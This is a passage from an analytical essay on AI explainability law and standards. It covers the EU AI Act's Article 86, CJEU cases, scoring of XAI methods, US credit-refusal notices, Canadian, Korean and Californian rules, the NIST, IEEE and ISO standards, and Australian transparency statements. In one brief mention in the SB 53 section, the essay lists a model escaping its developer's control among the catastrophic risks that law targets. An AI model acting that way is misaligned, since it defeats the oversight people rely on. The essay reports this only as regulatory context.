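The Sofia court sent another request in the same dispute in July 2025. CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the judges rejected it as manifestly inadmissible because it did not contain enough information.

The other request about Article 86 concerns two insurers and an expert who used software to write a report for the court. The Sofia judges ask whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm, down to elementary calculations, and whether they may ask about provisions that do not apply yet. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending and comments that requiring a full account would make commercial software practically unusable in court, while not requiring it would let the software licence determine how much anyone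 can explain. The judgment about CK suggests a compromise, in which the software company could disclose the details to the court alone and the court could decide how much the parties need to see.

Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither of these requests could succeed under Article 86, at least not yet, and that both had problems beyond timing.

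### Which explanation methods fit the Act?

Once the duties apply, providers and deployers will have to choose tools to meet them. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods that work with any kind of model. They started from 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and focused on those that appeared in at least ten of the surveys.

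The researchers gave each explanation method one to five points for each of seven properties, in three groups. Faithfulness covers whether an explanation cites only inputs that mattered, whether it misses any that did, and whether it covers the model's whole reasoning. Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether someone can manipulate the explanations. Complexity covers how short and how detailed the explanations are. ChatGPT suggested initial scores, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

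A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. After dividing the points by five, the researchers calculated a weighted average for each group:

group score = sum of (λ × points) / sum of λ

The overall score is the unweighted average of the group scores. For Article 86, they judged that an explanation must be faithful, stable and short but need not be complete, since the article requires only the "main elements". They excluded methods that describe only a model's general behavior, because an affected person needs an explanation of her own case.

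The table shows the five best methods for Article 86. Sovrano and colleagues list the overall scores of the top three, and their formula gives the other two the same score as RuleSHAP.

| Method | What it provides | Faithfulness | Robustness | Shortness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each input's share of the output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that nearly always gives the same result | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
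| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP values | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Small sets of features whose presence or absence decides the case | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactual explanations | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP also came first for the information that providers owe deployers under Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation under Article 11 (0.76). RuleSHAP came second for both, and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one input, came third.

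SHAP's lead for Article 86 is fairly clear, but the order of the other methods is not. If DiCE had received two points out of five for stability instead of one, its overall score would have been 0.71 and it would have overtaken Anchors. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the points, which are a matter of judgment.

Averaging the scores is also an odd way to measure compliance. Anchors received the lowest possible score for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory, and still came second because its rules are short. A court would be unlikely to excuse a bank that gave an applicant a different reason each time she asked just because each reason was brief. It would make more sense to set a minimum score for each mandatory property and rank only the methods that meet every minimum.

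The study does not test whether affected people understand the explanations. SHAP scored highest for faithfulness, but even a correct SHAP value can mislead an applicant, as the toy network illustrated. The CJEU suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, which a SHAP value does not show.

Sovrano and colleagues deliberately do not cover how to present explanations. They recommend relying on methods like SHAP for evidence and adding counterfactual examples or simple rules when the audience needs something simpler. They also warn that their scores do not prove compliance. Günther and colleagues think explanation cards, which state how far an explanation holds, could help with some of the Act's requirements.

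### Standards that are not ready

Companies usually prefer following a technical standard to interpreting a law. The AI Act provides for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard could turn "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 into a list of things for a provider to measure and write down.

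These standards are late, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one of the main reasons for deferring the high-risk rules, along with missing guidance and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Commission still has to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, noted that the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also still a draft in August. The codes of practice for marking AI-generated content and for general-purpose models give companies less protection than a standard would, because following them does not create a presumption of compliance.

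Standards for the high-risk requirements will help the software firm more than the bank, because they cover what a provider must build and document under Chapter III. Article 86 is outside that chapter, so even if the provider follows every standard, the bank might still be unsure what counts as a "clear and meaningful" explanation to a refused applicant. The CK judgment is probably the best guide available. It interprets the GDPR, not the AI Act, but both laws use the word "meaningful" and aim to help people challenge decisions.

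## How do other laws and standards name the audience and the purpose?

Outside the European Union, what the refused applicant can find out depends on where she lives and who refused her. The table compares four examples, none of which requires anyone to understand a whole model: a US rule on refusing credit, a Canadian directive for government departments, South Korea's AI Basic Act, and SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models.

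| Instrument | Who must inform | Who is informed | About what | What for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Lenders | Applicants they refuse | The principal reasons | To see why, and to guard against discrimination |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The public, and people refused a benefit or service | How the system works in general, and what led to the decision | To understand the decision and challenge it |
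| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop high-impact AI or offer services based on it | Users and affected people | Results, main criteria and training data | Safety and reliability in general |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The public and the state's emergency office | Safety plans, risk assessments and serious incidents | To watch for catastrophic risks and respond to them |

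### A US lender's reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* says adverse action notices are meant to make credit decisions transparent and protect applicants.

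Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must do so in writing and either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025). Under Regulation B, the lender cannot say only that she did not meet its internal standards or reach the required score.

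The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must give the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with credit. A convincing justification written afterwards is therefore not enough, just as it would not have been enough for CK in Austria. The duty also applies when a loan officer makes the decision without software.

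But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the bank's toy network, a higher age raises the estimated risk for the first applicant and lowers it for the second, so neither could tell from a letter that listed only "age" whether they were too old or too young.

The lender must give the principal reasons, and the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. To pick them, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If people who just passed average 30 and 25, she is furthest behind on residence. If all applicants average 45 and 27, she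 is furthest behind on income. A letter that gives four reasons would mention both, but if the lender scores twenty factors, its choice of comparison group, or "contrast class" in van Fraassen's terms, may determine which ones she reads about.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is not true of a neural network. For example, suppose two people of the second applicant's age only just get a loan. One lives in her district but has an income of 0.45 instead of 0.2. The other has her income but lives in a district with a score of 0.25 instead of 0.4. She falls short of the first person only on income, and of the second only on her home address. The lender may use other methods if the results are substantially similar, but it must not leave out any principal reason. The interpretation doesn't explain how to identify the principal reasons when the factors interact like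 this.

The applicant would learn less from this notice than from the explanation the European judges suggested to the Vienna court, because the lender doesn't have to tell her what income would have been enough. She might see the word "income" and ask which figure the lender had used, but the notice doesn't have to include that figure. However, the lender has to send the notice without being asked, whereas in Europe she has to request an explanation under Article 15.

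The duty predates machine learning but is still current. CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002* of the federal code contained the sample refusal notices when checked on 24 August 2026.

### Canada grades its duties by what is at stake

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, so it doesn't cover a private bank. A department that used the same network to decide on loans to farmers would have to comply.

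The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Systems from before that date had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*. The government also confirmed in June 2026 that it would not propose a general AI law, so the directive remains its main set of rules for such decisions.

Before using a system, the department fills in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A score of up to 25 per cent of the risk points means Level I, up to 50 per cent Level II, up to 75 per cent Level III, and anything higher Level IV. If the department gets at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, it can deduct 15 per cent from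 its risk score.

Suppose the farm loan system scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it in Level III. If the department also scores 62 points for safeguards, it can reduce the 90 to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. At Level II the software can decide alone, whereas an official must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The explanation duties also depend on the system's level. Under the 2023 version of the directive, a department with a Level I system had to publish a general explanation of common results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one such system list what the explanation must cover: the system's role, the input data and their source, the criteria for evaluating the data, the output, and the principal factors behind a decision.

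From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit or service must also get an explanation of their own case. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft for the 2025 amendment, kept this division and described the individual explanation in more detail. The explanation would have to give the reason or justification for the decision, the principal factors that led to the system's output, and how officials used that output. The draft gave "scoring or weights of certain factors" as an example of how to describe the factors.

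A refused farmer would then get both a justification and an account of causes, which is close to the right Vredenburgh defends. The part about officials would also have helped the job candidate in the municipality's recruitment case, who couldn't tell how her scores had led to a rejection. But the reference to weights suits a simple scoring system better than a large network, in which no single weight corresponds to income.

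The directive has audiences other than the farmer, who gets a letter in plain language. The draft required departments to train staff to explain the system, and at Levels III and IV this training had to cover its technical aspects. At Level II and above, outside experts had to review the system, and the department had to publish the review or a summary. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to test it for audits and court cases and to let outsiders examine it.

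The farmer's position is weaker than this suggests, because the directive binds departments internally but gives affected people no concrete way to enforce it (Mabkhout, 2026, *Directive*). He can still challenge the decision about his loan, and a court may then examine how the department applied the directive. Departments also seem slow to comply. Mabkhout counted only 32 published assessments, although a government register lists more than 400 AI systems. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the register includes systems still under development and others the directive doesn't cover.

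### Explanations as far as the technology allows

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, such as AI used for loan screening.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that provide high-impact AI to give a "meaningful explanation" of the AI's results, the main criteria and principles behind them, and a summary of the training data (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The draft enforcement decree also required them to post on their websites the main points of their explanation methods and the contact details of the person responsible for supervising the system (Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*).

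The Act limits the duty to what is technically possible. A lender could argue that nobody can yet say which criteria its large network uses, so it has nothing more to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a similar argument in CK's case. Simple tools, such as rerunning the network with a different income, could provide part of the explanation. How much Korean applicants learn will depend on whether the authorities accept the lender's argument despite this.

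It's also unclear whether a bank owes the explanation at all. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Act binds developers and those who provide AI products or services using a developer's AI. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring network is clearly a developer. A bank that uses the network to select borrowers provides loans, so it is arguably the firm's customer rather than a provider of AI. The European AI Act avoids this problem by placing the duty to explain individual decisions on the deployer.

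The Act is even vaguer about the purpose. It sets out the general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, but doesn't specify whether the explanation is meant to help them contest a decision, correct an error or plan. A summary of the training data might help a regulator look for bias, but it would do little to help an applicant whose income a clerk had mistyped. In September 2025 the government planned a period of guidance before imposing fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, so companies may have some time to work out what the government expects.

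By contrast, Cooley reports that the Act's safety duties apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whatever people use them for.

### What Californians learn about the largest models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses almost the same threshold. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

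Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

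Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, which the public may not know exist. Any developer covered by the law must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

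SB 53's audience is everyone who might suffer from a disaster and the officials who might be able to prevent one. It doesn't entitle people affected by a particular decision to an explanation. The case for understanding a whole network is strongest when the purpose is to prevent disasters, but the law doesn't require developers to explain how their models work. It accepts a description of the tests and precautions they chose, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

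An honest report can still describe a weak assessment, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Readers of a report published under SB 53 could spot similar weaknesses if it contained enough detail. But developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as they describe and justify what they removed. Such details can matter. The public version of Anthropic's report, for instance, left out examples that mattered to METR.

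### Four principles for an explanation

Technical standards can be more explicit about the audience than laws. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed voluntary principles in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The first is that a system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. This principle alone is very easy to meet, since the reasons could be wrong or incomprehensible.

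The second principle is that the intended audience can understand the explanation, so the bank may need one version for the applicant and another for the regulator. The third is that the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced its output. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the output. The bank could explain truthfully how it arrived at an estimate of 73 per cent even if the estimate were wrong.

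These two principles can conflict, because a short explanation the applicant understands will leave out details the regulator needs. NIST accepts that audiences may need different levels of detail, and that the standard for accuracy may vary by audience. This seems reasonable as long as the short version doesn't imply anything false, such as that every applicant with an income of 0.45 gets a loan.

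The fourth principle is that a system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. If the bank's network was trained only on data from people with regular salaries, it should flag an application from a self-employed musician instead of producing an estimate. A clear and faithful explanation of that estimate could still leave out the fact that the training data included no similar case.

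### A separate grade for each audience

IEEE, an international association of engineers, went further with a standard that lets assessors grade transparency. The standard, 7001-2021, covers autonomous systems, including software that makes decisions. Winfield, Booth and colleagues, who worked on it, explain the approach in *IEEE P7001* (2021). It distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system gets a separate level from 0 to 5 for each group, and its developers can also use the levels to specify in advance how transparent it should be.

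For users, Winfield and colleagues describe these levels:

| Level | What users get | What the bank could give its staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | Only the estimate |
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with examples of its behaviour | A manual with sample applications |
| 2 | Interactive training in which they can rehearse situations | A practice version of the program |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | A button that shows which inputs mattered most |
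| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | A form for testing a different income or address |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs | An assistant that explains each estimate as it appears |

The bank's system reaches level 4 for staff if the bank provides everything except the assistant and the explanations are faithful. This is true even if the network has a billion weights that nobody can interpret. The what-if questions at level 4 may be easier to answer than the question at level 3, because staff can answer them by running the network again, whereas a list of the inputs that mattered most depends on a method like SHAP and the comparison it uses.

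For accident investigators, the grade depends on what the system records. If the bank deletes its records every night, the system gets level 0 for this group, even though it gets level 4 for staff. Keeping each application, each estimate and the version of the weights would raise the grade and let the investigator find the mistyped income. Level 5, the top level, also requires a record of the reasons for decisions. A log of the network's intermediate sums would hardly count as one, so level 5 is much harder to reach for a large network than for a readable list of rules.

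Averaging the two grades would give a level 2, which would be wrong for both groups. The bank can also use the separate levels to decide what to fix, since better logs would help investigators but a better manual would not.

The refused applicant doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups, because none consists of the people a system makes decisions about. She might count as a user if she fills in the application online, or as a member of the public if a clerk does it for her, so the transparency she gets could depend on who fills in the form. A bank that adopted the standard would do better to write a sixth set of levels for applicants, perhaps starting with a notice that software is involved and rising to an explanation of what would have changed the decision.

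### International definitions with gaps to fill

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a terminology standard from the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC, defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. Like the US credit rule, this definition covers only the important factors, so a developer can meet it without accounting for every weight in the model.

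ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers explainability in more detail. It sets out what different stakeholders may want from explanations and describes methods that could serve those aims at each stage of a system's life. A developer looking for a fault and an applicant contesting a refusal can therefore need different methods for the same network. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) covers transparency in general and provides a taxonomy of the information people may need about a system, its data and its use. Both documents help the bank list what it could tell people, but neither sets a score its system must reach.

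The terminology standard also defines a system's transparency as the availability of appropriate information about it to relevant stakeholders. This makes transparency relative to an audience, but whoever applies the definition must decide which information is appropriate and which stakeholders are relevant. The bank could regard only its staff and the regulator as relevant, or decide that an applicant needs only the result. US lenders have less freedom, because Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal.

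## What goes wrong when the standard depends on the audience?

If a bank is allowed to decide which stakeholders are relevant, it can call its system transparent without telling a refused applicant anything. A requirement of full understanding would at least be the same for everyone. Critics of relative standards also worry that different audiences need incompatible things or ask the wrong questions, that faults stay hidden if nobody asks about them, and that people may learn the reasons for a decision but have no power to change it.

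### Setting one's own test

A relative standard has to specify who the audience is, which questions count and how good the answers must be. If the rules leave any of this open, the organisation that owes the explanation will usually decide it, and it has an interest in keeping the expense and effort low. When public bodies buy AI systems without specifying transparency in enough detail, they in effect let the supplier decide how good the explanations must be, and *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) warns that explainability may then remain "a best-effort feature rather than a guaranteed capability".

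The best evidence on this problem comes from Australia, where since February 2025 most federal departments and agencies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* (2024) sets a common format, which is meant to build public trust and let people compare agencies.

Bano and Zowghi (2026), in *AI Transparency*, analysed 92 of these statements. They grouped stakeholders by how much risk they bear, how much control they have, how involved they are and what they need to know. Someone claiming a benefit, for instance, may lose income because of a system she can't influence, while the official in charge of the system has a lot of control and little to lose. They then turned the government's criteria into a scoring rubric and assessed how well both the criteria and the statements served each group.

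Most statements had the required structure and consistently met the criteria that matter to people with a lot of control. Fewer criteria were the ones that matter most to people with high risk and little control, and agencies addressed these with less substance. Bano and Zowghi call this the "transparency illusion". The documents comply and so seem transparent, but they serve the most exposed people worst.

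An agency could therefore follow the rules fully and still tell benefit claimants very little. The study is limited, though, because it rates documents against the researchers' account of what each class needs rather than testing what claimants can do after reading them.

The Australian statements cover regulatory compliance more than impact on the public. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) labelled the contents of 101 statements. All of them discussed compliance with regulations, in an average of 8.2 passages each. Only 74 per cent discussed the impact on the public, with an average of 1.6 passages. The median statement was about 500 words long, but the typical text scored at college level on a standard readability formula.

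Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, read 110 statements and found many cases of what they call "literal compliance". Australia's Treasury, for example, states that the public does not directly interact with its AI, and is not significantly affected by it, without human intervention. This could mean that nobody outside the Treasury deals with its AI, that the AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them a lot but an official steps in. Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording in this way. The agencies were answering the question they had been given, which combined three different facts.

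An organisation can also narrow what counts as AI. The Australian Taxation Office excludes rules-based analytics, in line with the usual international definition. But Pan and colleagues point out that a program can learn rules from data and then apply them mechanically. Such a system may keep the faults of its training data and still fall outside the duty to report.

Pan and colleagues don't regard all this as a failure, because they think the statements are designed to assure people that someone is governing AI. In their view, critics expect technical detail the documents were never meant to provide. This is a fair answer to an engineer who wants to audit the systems, but it is less convincing for ordinary readers, since the standard's stated aim is to win the public's trust.

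A standard that ignores the audience probably wouldn't avoid these problems. If the law required full understanding of every network, no large network would currently pass, so a regulator would have to ban them all or grant exceptions. In granting exceptions, the regulator would have to decide which to grant and for whom, and so would make the same choices with less public discussion. Bano and Zowghi's criticism also relies on a standard that depends on the audience, because they can only show that the statements fail claimants by asking what claimants need.

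A better reply is to take the choice of audience away from the organisation. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), drawing on earlier work, suggests asking whether the system has a moral or contractual obligation to someone. This test is meant to exclude people whose interest is purely financial, and one of the paper's examples is the owner of a for-profit prison. The test works well for the refused applicant, because the bank owes her fair treatment whether or not it wants her as an audience. It works less well for the prison owner, who may well have a contract and so would not be excluded. A bank that applied the test to itself could also deny that it owed the applicant anything, so a law has to state the obligation.

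### Do different audiences want different things?

The BAIR Responsible AI Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, compares transparency to the documentation for a building, where occupants need signs and exits, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. These needs are compatible in a building, but with AI they may conflict, or the people who design the system may meet only their own.

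In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026. The 400 respondents rated the importance of 13 features, such as source citations, privacy information and independent audits, and reported whether an AI tool they used had each one.

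The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available, leaving out those who didn't know. If a feature scored 90 for importance and was available according to 40 per cent of people, the gap would be 50 points.

| | End-users | Policymakers | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 49% | 53% |
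| Average gap across the 13 features | 35 points | 22 points | 17 points |
| Gap for indicators of the AI's confidence | 55 points | 30 points | 29 points |
| Know or have used system cards (documents describing an AI system) | 29% | 68% | 73% |

(A note to one of the paper's charts gives slightly larger average gaps of 35.6, 23.0 and 19.4 points.)

All three groups put accuracy and privacy first when asked what matters most in using AI tools. They also gave most features similar importance ratings, so the gaps differ mainly because end-users were less likely to think they had the features. For example, 80 per cent of builders said privacy information was available, compared with 66 per cent of end-users. Smith and colleagues suggest that builders know better where to find such information and how to read it.

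This is some evidence against the objection, because the groups' aims don't conflict much. It also fits Hayes and colleagues' definition of transparency, under which a privacy policy can be accessible to a builder but not to someone who doesn't know where to look.

The differences between groups are more informative than the sizes of the gaps, because a rating of importance and a percentage of users measure different things. The survey also recorded what people believed about their tools, not what the tools had, and 121 of the 400 couldn't say whether independent audits were available. The end-users were people who use generative AI, not people whom a bank or a welfare office has assessed with it, so the survey doesn't show what the refused applicant would want.

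An earlier study may help explain why builders are better served. For the Mozilla Foundation report *AI Transparency in Practice*, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed or interviewed 59 builders who had experience with transparency. These builders focused mainly on accuracy and finding bugs, rather than on helping affected people understand decisions. Only 19 of the 52 survey participants finished the questionnaire, but one would expect builders with transparency experience to care more about affected people than most builders do.

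Policymakers may have a similar blind spot. About a third of them prioritized knowing whether something comes from an AI, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of end-users and builders. Smith and colleagues note that some recent laws, including Article 50 of the EU AI Act, focus on this kind of disclosure.

Some audiences' interests do conflict. An applicant who wants to check whether a credit agency treated her consistently may need other customers' scores, and those customers have a right to privacy. A single standard for everyone would only settle this conflict in advance, by publishing everybody's scores or nobody's. Letting a court see the scores on her behalf, as the European judges proposed for trade secrets and other people's data, seems better than either.

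### Asking the wrong question

An audience may be badly served even when it gets exactly what it asks for. Smith and colleagues also asked people to choose the three features they would find most useful in different scenarios. When end-users imagined asking an AI about their health, only 8 per cent chose a way to seek redress and 4 per cent chose independent audits. Many more chose sources and explanations.

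These are sensible choices for someone deciding whether to believe an answer. But if the answer is wrong and harms her, she will need redress and may depend on an auditor to find out that the same fault has harmed others. A designer who relied only on these choices would leave out both redress and auditing. So although asking people what they want helps designers discover neglected needs, it is a poor way to decide which protections to drop.

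Needs also change with the situation. In an everyday scenario, 12 per cent of end-users chose information about what the AI should not be used for, compared with 44 per cent of the same group in the health scenario. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve all users and contexts, and warn against treating the agreement about goals as evidence for one.

Brännström and colleagues derive questions from rights and duties, which solves part of this problem. But it doesn't help with faults that no listed duty would prompt anyone to ask about, or with purposes that arise only after the system is in use.

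### One record for every audience

Developers, staff and auditors often apply separate explanation methods to the same model, and the results can contradict each other. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent record of a model's behaviour that anyone with access could consult for different purposes, including answering unexpected questions.

The proposal borrows from van Fraassen's philosophy of science. He held that a good scientific theory has to agree with everything people have observed, but need not be true about things they can't observe. Müller and colleagues apply this idea by pairing a network with rules that people can read. The rules must give the same output as the network in every recorded case. If a new case breaks a rule, the people keeping the record must revise the rules by a procedure they set out in advance. They must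 also document what they recorded and every choice they made, so that outsiders can check both.

The researchers tried this on a small network that estimates the age of abalone, a kind of edible sea snail, from seven measurements. It sorts them into three classes and is right 64 per cent of the time. The program that keeps the record works as follows:

1. It notes the measurements of an abalone and the class the network chose.
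2. It uses LIME, a method that makes many small changes to a case and observes how the output changes, to find up to three measurements that most favoured this class.
3. It looks for a rule about these measurements that covers the case, such as "if the weight and length are within these limits, the network chooses the oldest class".
4. If no rule covers the case, it stretches an existing one or adds a new one. If a rule gives the wrong class, it breaks up the rule and reassigns its cases.
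5. If two abalone have identical values for the chosen measurements but the network puts them in different classes, it allows one more measurement per rule and rebuilds everything.

After 4,177 cases, the record contained 20 rules. The program had updated them 187 times, so about one case in 22 didn't fit the existing rules.

Different people can then query the same record. A worker who asks why the network classified an abalone as too young gets the rule that covers it. If she asks what would change the result, she gets the nearest rule that assigns a different class. An auditor can get an overview of which measurements matter for which kinds of abalone. If two answers seem to conflict, someone can trace both back to the same rules and cases.

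In the bank's case, such a record would make it harder to give the applicant and the regulator different accounts. For example, the false rule that the network refuses everyone with an income below 0.45 would stand only until the network accepted someone from another district with a lower income. The bank would then have to revise the rule, whereas nothing would force it to correct a letter it had already sent.

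The record also helps when purposes change. If a regulator starts to worry about home addresses two years from now, she can examine old decisions that the bank recorded for another reason.

But it contains only behaviour that someone has observed. If nobody from a certain district has ever applied, a fault that affects only that district won't appear. The bank could add invented applications to look for such faults, but it would have to think of the right ones. The program in the experiment also rejects a case if all of LIME's scores for it are negative, and an auditor might well want to see those cases.

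The rules also don't show how the network works. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of rules could match the same cases, and they don't claim to have found the network's real reasoning. A reader can't always predict the outcome of a new case from the rules alone, because the program first has to run LIME on the network to determine which rules apply.

The record describes one fixed version of a network, so a bank would need a new record each time it retrained its network. An experiment with seven measurements is also weak evidence that the method would work for a language model. Somebody also has to decide who may read the record. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal can't compensate for missing access or guarantee that everyone gets the access they want.

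### Knowing the reason but having no say

Suppose the bank truthfully tells the second applicant that her home address raised her estimated risk, and that she would have got the loan if she lived in another district. She can't afford to move, the bank can legally use her address, and every other bank uses the same network. The explanation helps her understand the decision but doesn't change her situation.

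Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, give the best-known account of this problem. They reject the assumption that seeing inside a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they describe ten limitations of transparency. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. Exposing bad behaviour can shame those responsible into changing it only if public criticism can hurt them. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have withstood many calls for openness. If bad practices continue after exposure, the public may become more cynical.

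Several other limitations of transparency make this worse. Individuals have to find and interpret the information themselves. An organisation can bury the important facts by releasing too many documents. If a system keeps changing, any description of it soon goes out of date.

Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system instead of only inside it. The bank's system includes the network, the staff who set the limit for refusals, the firm that sold the software and the rules that allow the use of addresses. To help the applicant, one would have to ask which of these could be changed and who has the authority to change them. Ananny and Crawford would keep transparency and treat each of its limitations as a clue to what else is needed. Where shame has no effect, for example, attention should turn to the imbalance of power.

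Public registers can obscure who has authority over a decision. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analyses the complete Canadian federal register of AI systems and finds that it leaves out how much discretion officials have, what infrastructure the systems depend on and how uncertain their results are. A citizen who doesn't know whether an official could have overruled the software can't tell whom to hold responsible.

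Some writers respond by making the ability to act part of the definition of transparency. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) calls transparency meaningful only if it is technically possible, connects to people's lives and supports the possibility of acting. The bank's letter would not meet this definition, however clear it was, because she has no remedy. The letter could still make the decision transparent to her under Hayes and colleagues' definition, and her lack of a remedy would be a separate problem.

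It seems better to keep the two problems apart, because they need different solutions. Applicants need both a letter clear enough to show them what to appeal against and a body that can hear the appeal. But the stricter definition is a useful warning to legislators, who may think they have protected applicants once the letters are clear.

This objection applies to every standard of transparency, not just relative ones. A complete account of the network's weights would give the applicant no more power than the letter does. If anything, a relative standard makes the problem easier to notice, because anyone who writes "so that she can contest the decision" has to consider whether she is able to contest it.

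Information still makes a difference. Weatherall and colleagues argue that nobody can hold an organisation accountable without knowing what it is doing. The person who uses the information doesn't have to be the person affected. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman argue that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. One refused applicant may be easy to ignore, but a journalist or consumer group that collects hundreds of refusals from the same district could persuade a legislature to change the rules.

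### Which safeguards help with which problem?

None of the usual safeguards answers every objection.

| Problem | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation picks an easy audience, question or threshold | A law that fixes them by rights and duties | Someone has to enforce the law |
| One person's answer would reveal another's data or a trade secret | A court or auditor that sees the details for her | She has to trust a check she can't repeat |
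| People don't know what to ask | Questions derived from duties, and a minimum owed to everyone | Faults that no duty brings to mind |
| A fault or a new purpose appears later | A common record, and auditors with deeper access | Behaviour that nobody has observed |
| People know the reasons but can't act on them | A body with the power to change the decision or the rule | Decisions that are lawful but unfair |

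Auditors with deeper access matter most where people can't judge an answer for themselves, but some independent checks need no special access. The Digital Transformation Agency told Weatherall and colleagues which 92 bodies it considered bound by the Australian policy, and they understood it to regard all of them as compliant. One of these bodies had stopped operating in 2014, according to the government's directory, and the researchers could find no statement from it. They also identified 30 other bodies that might be covered but for which they could find no statement.

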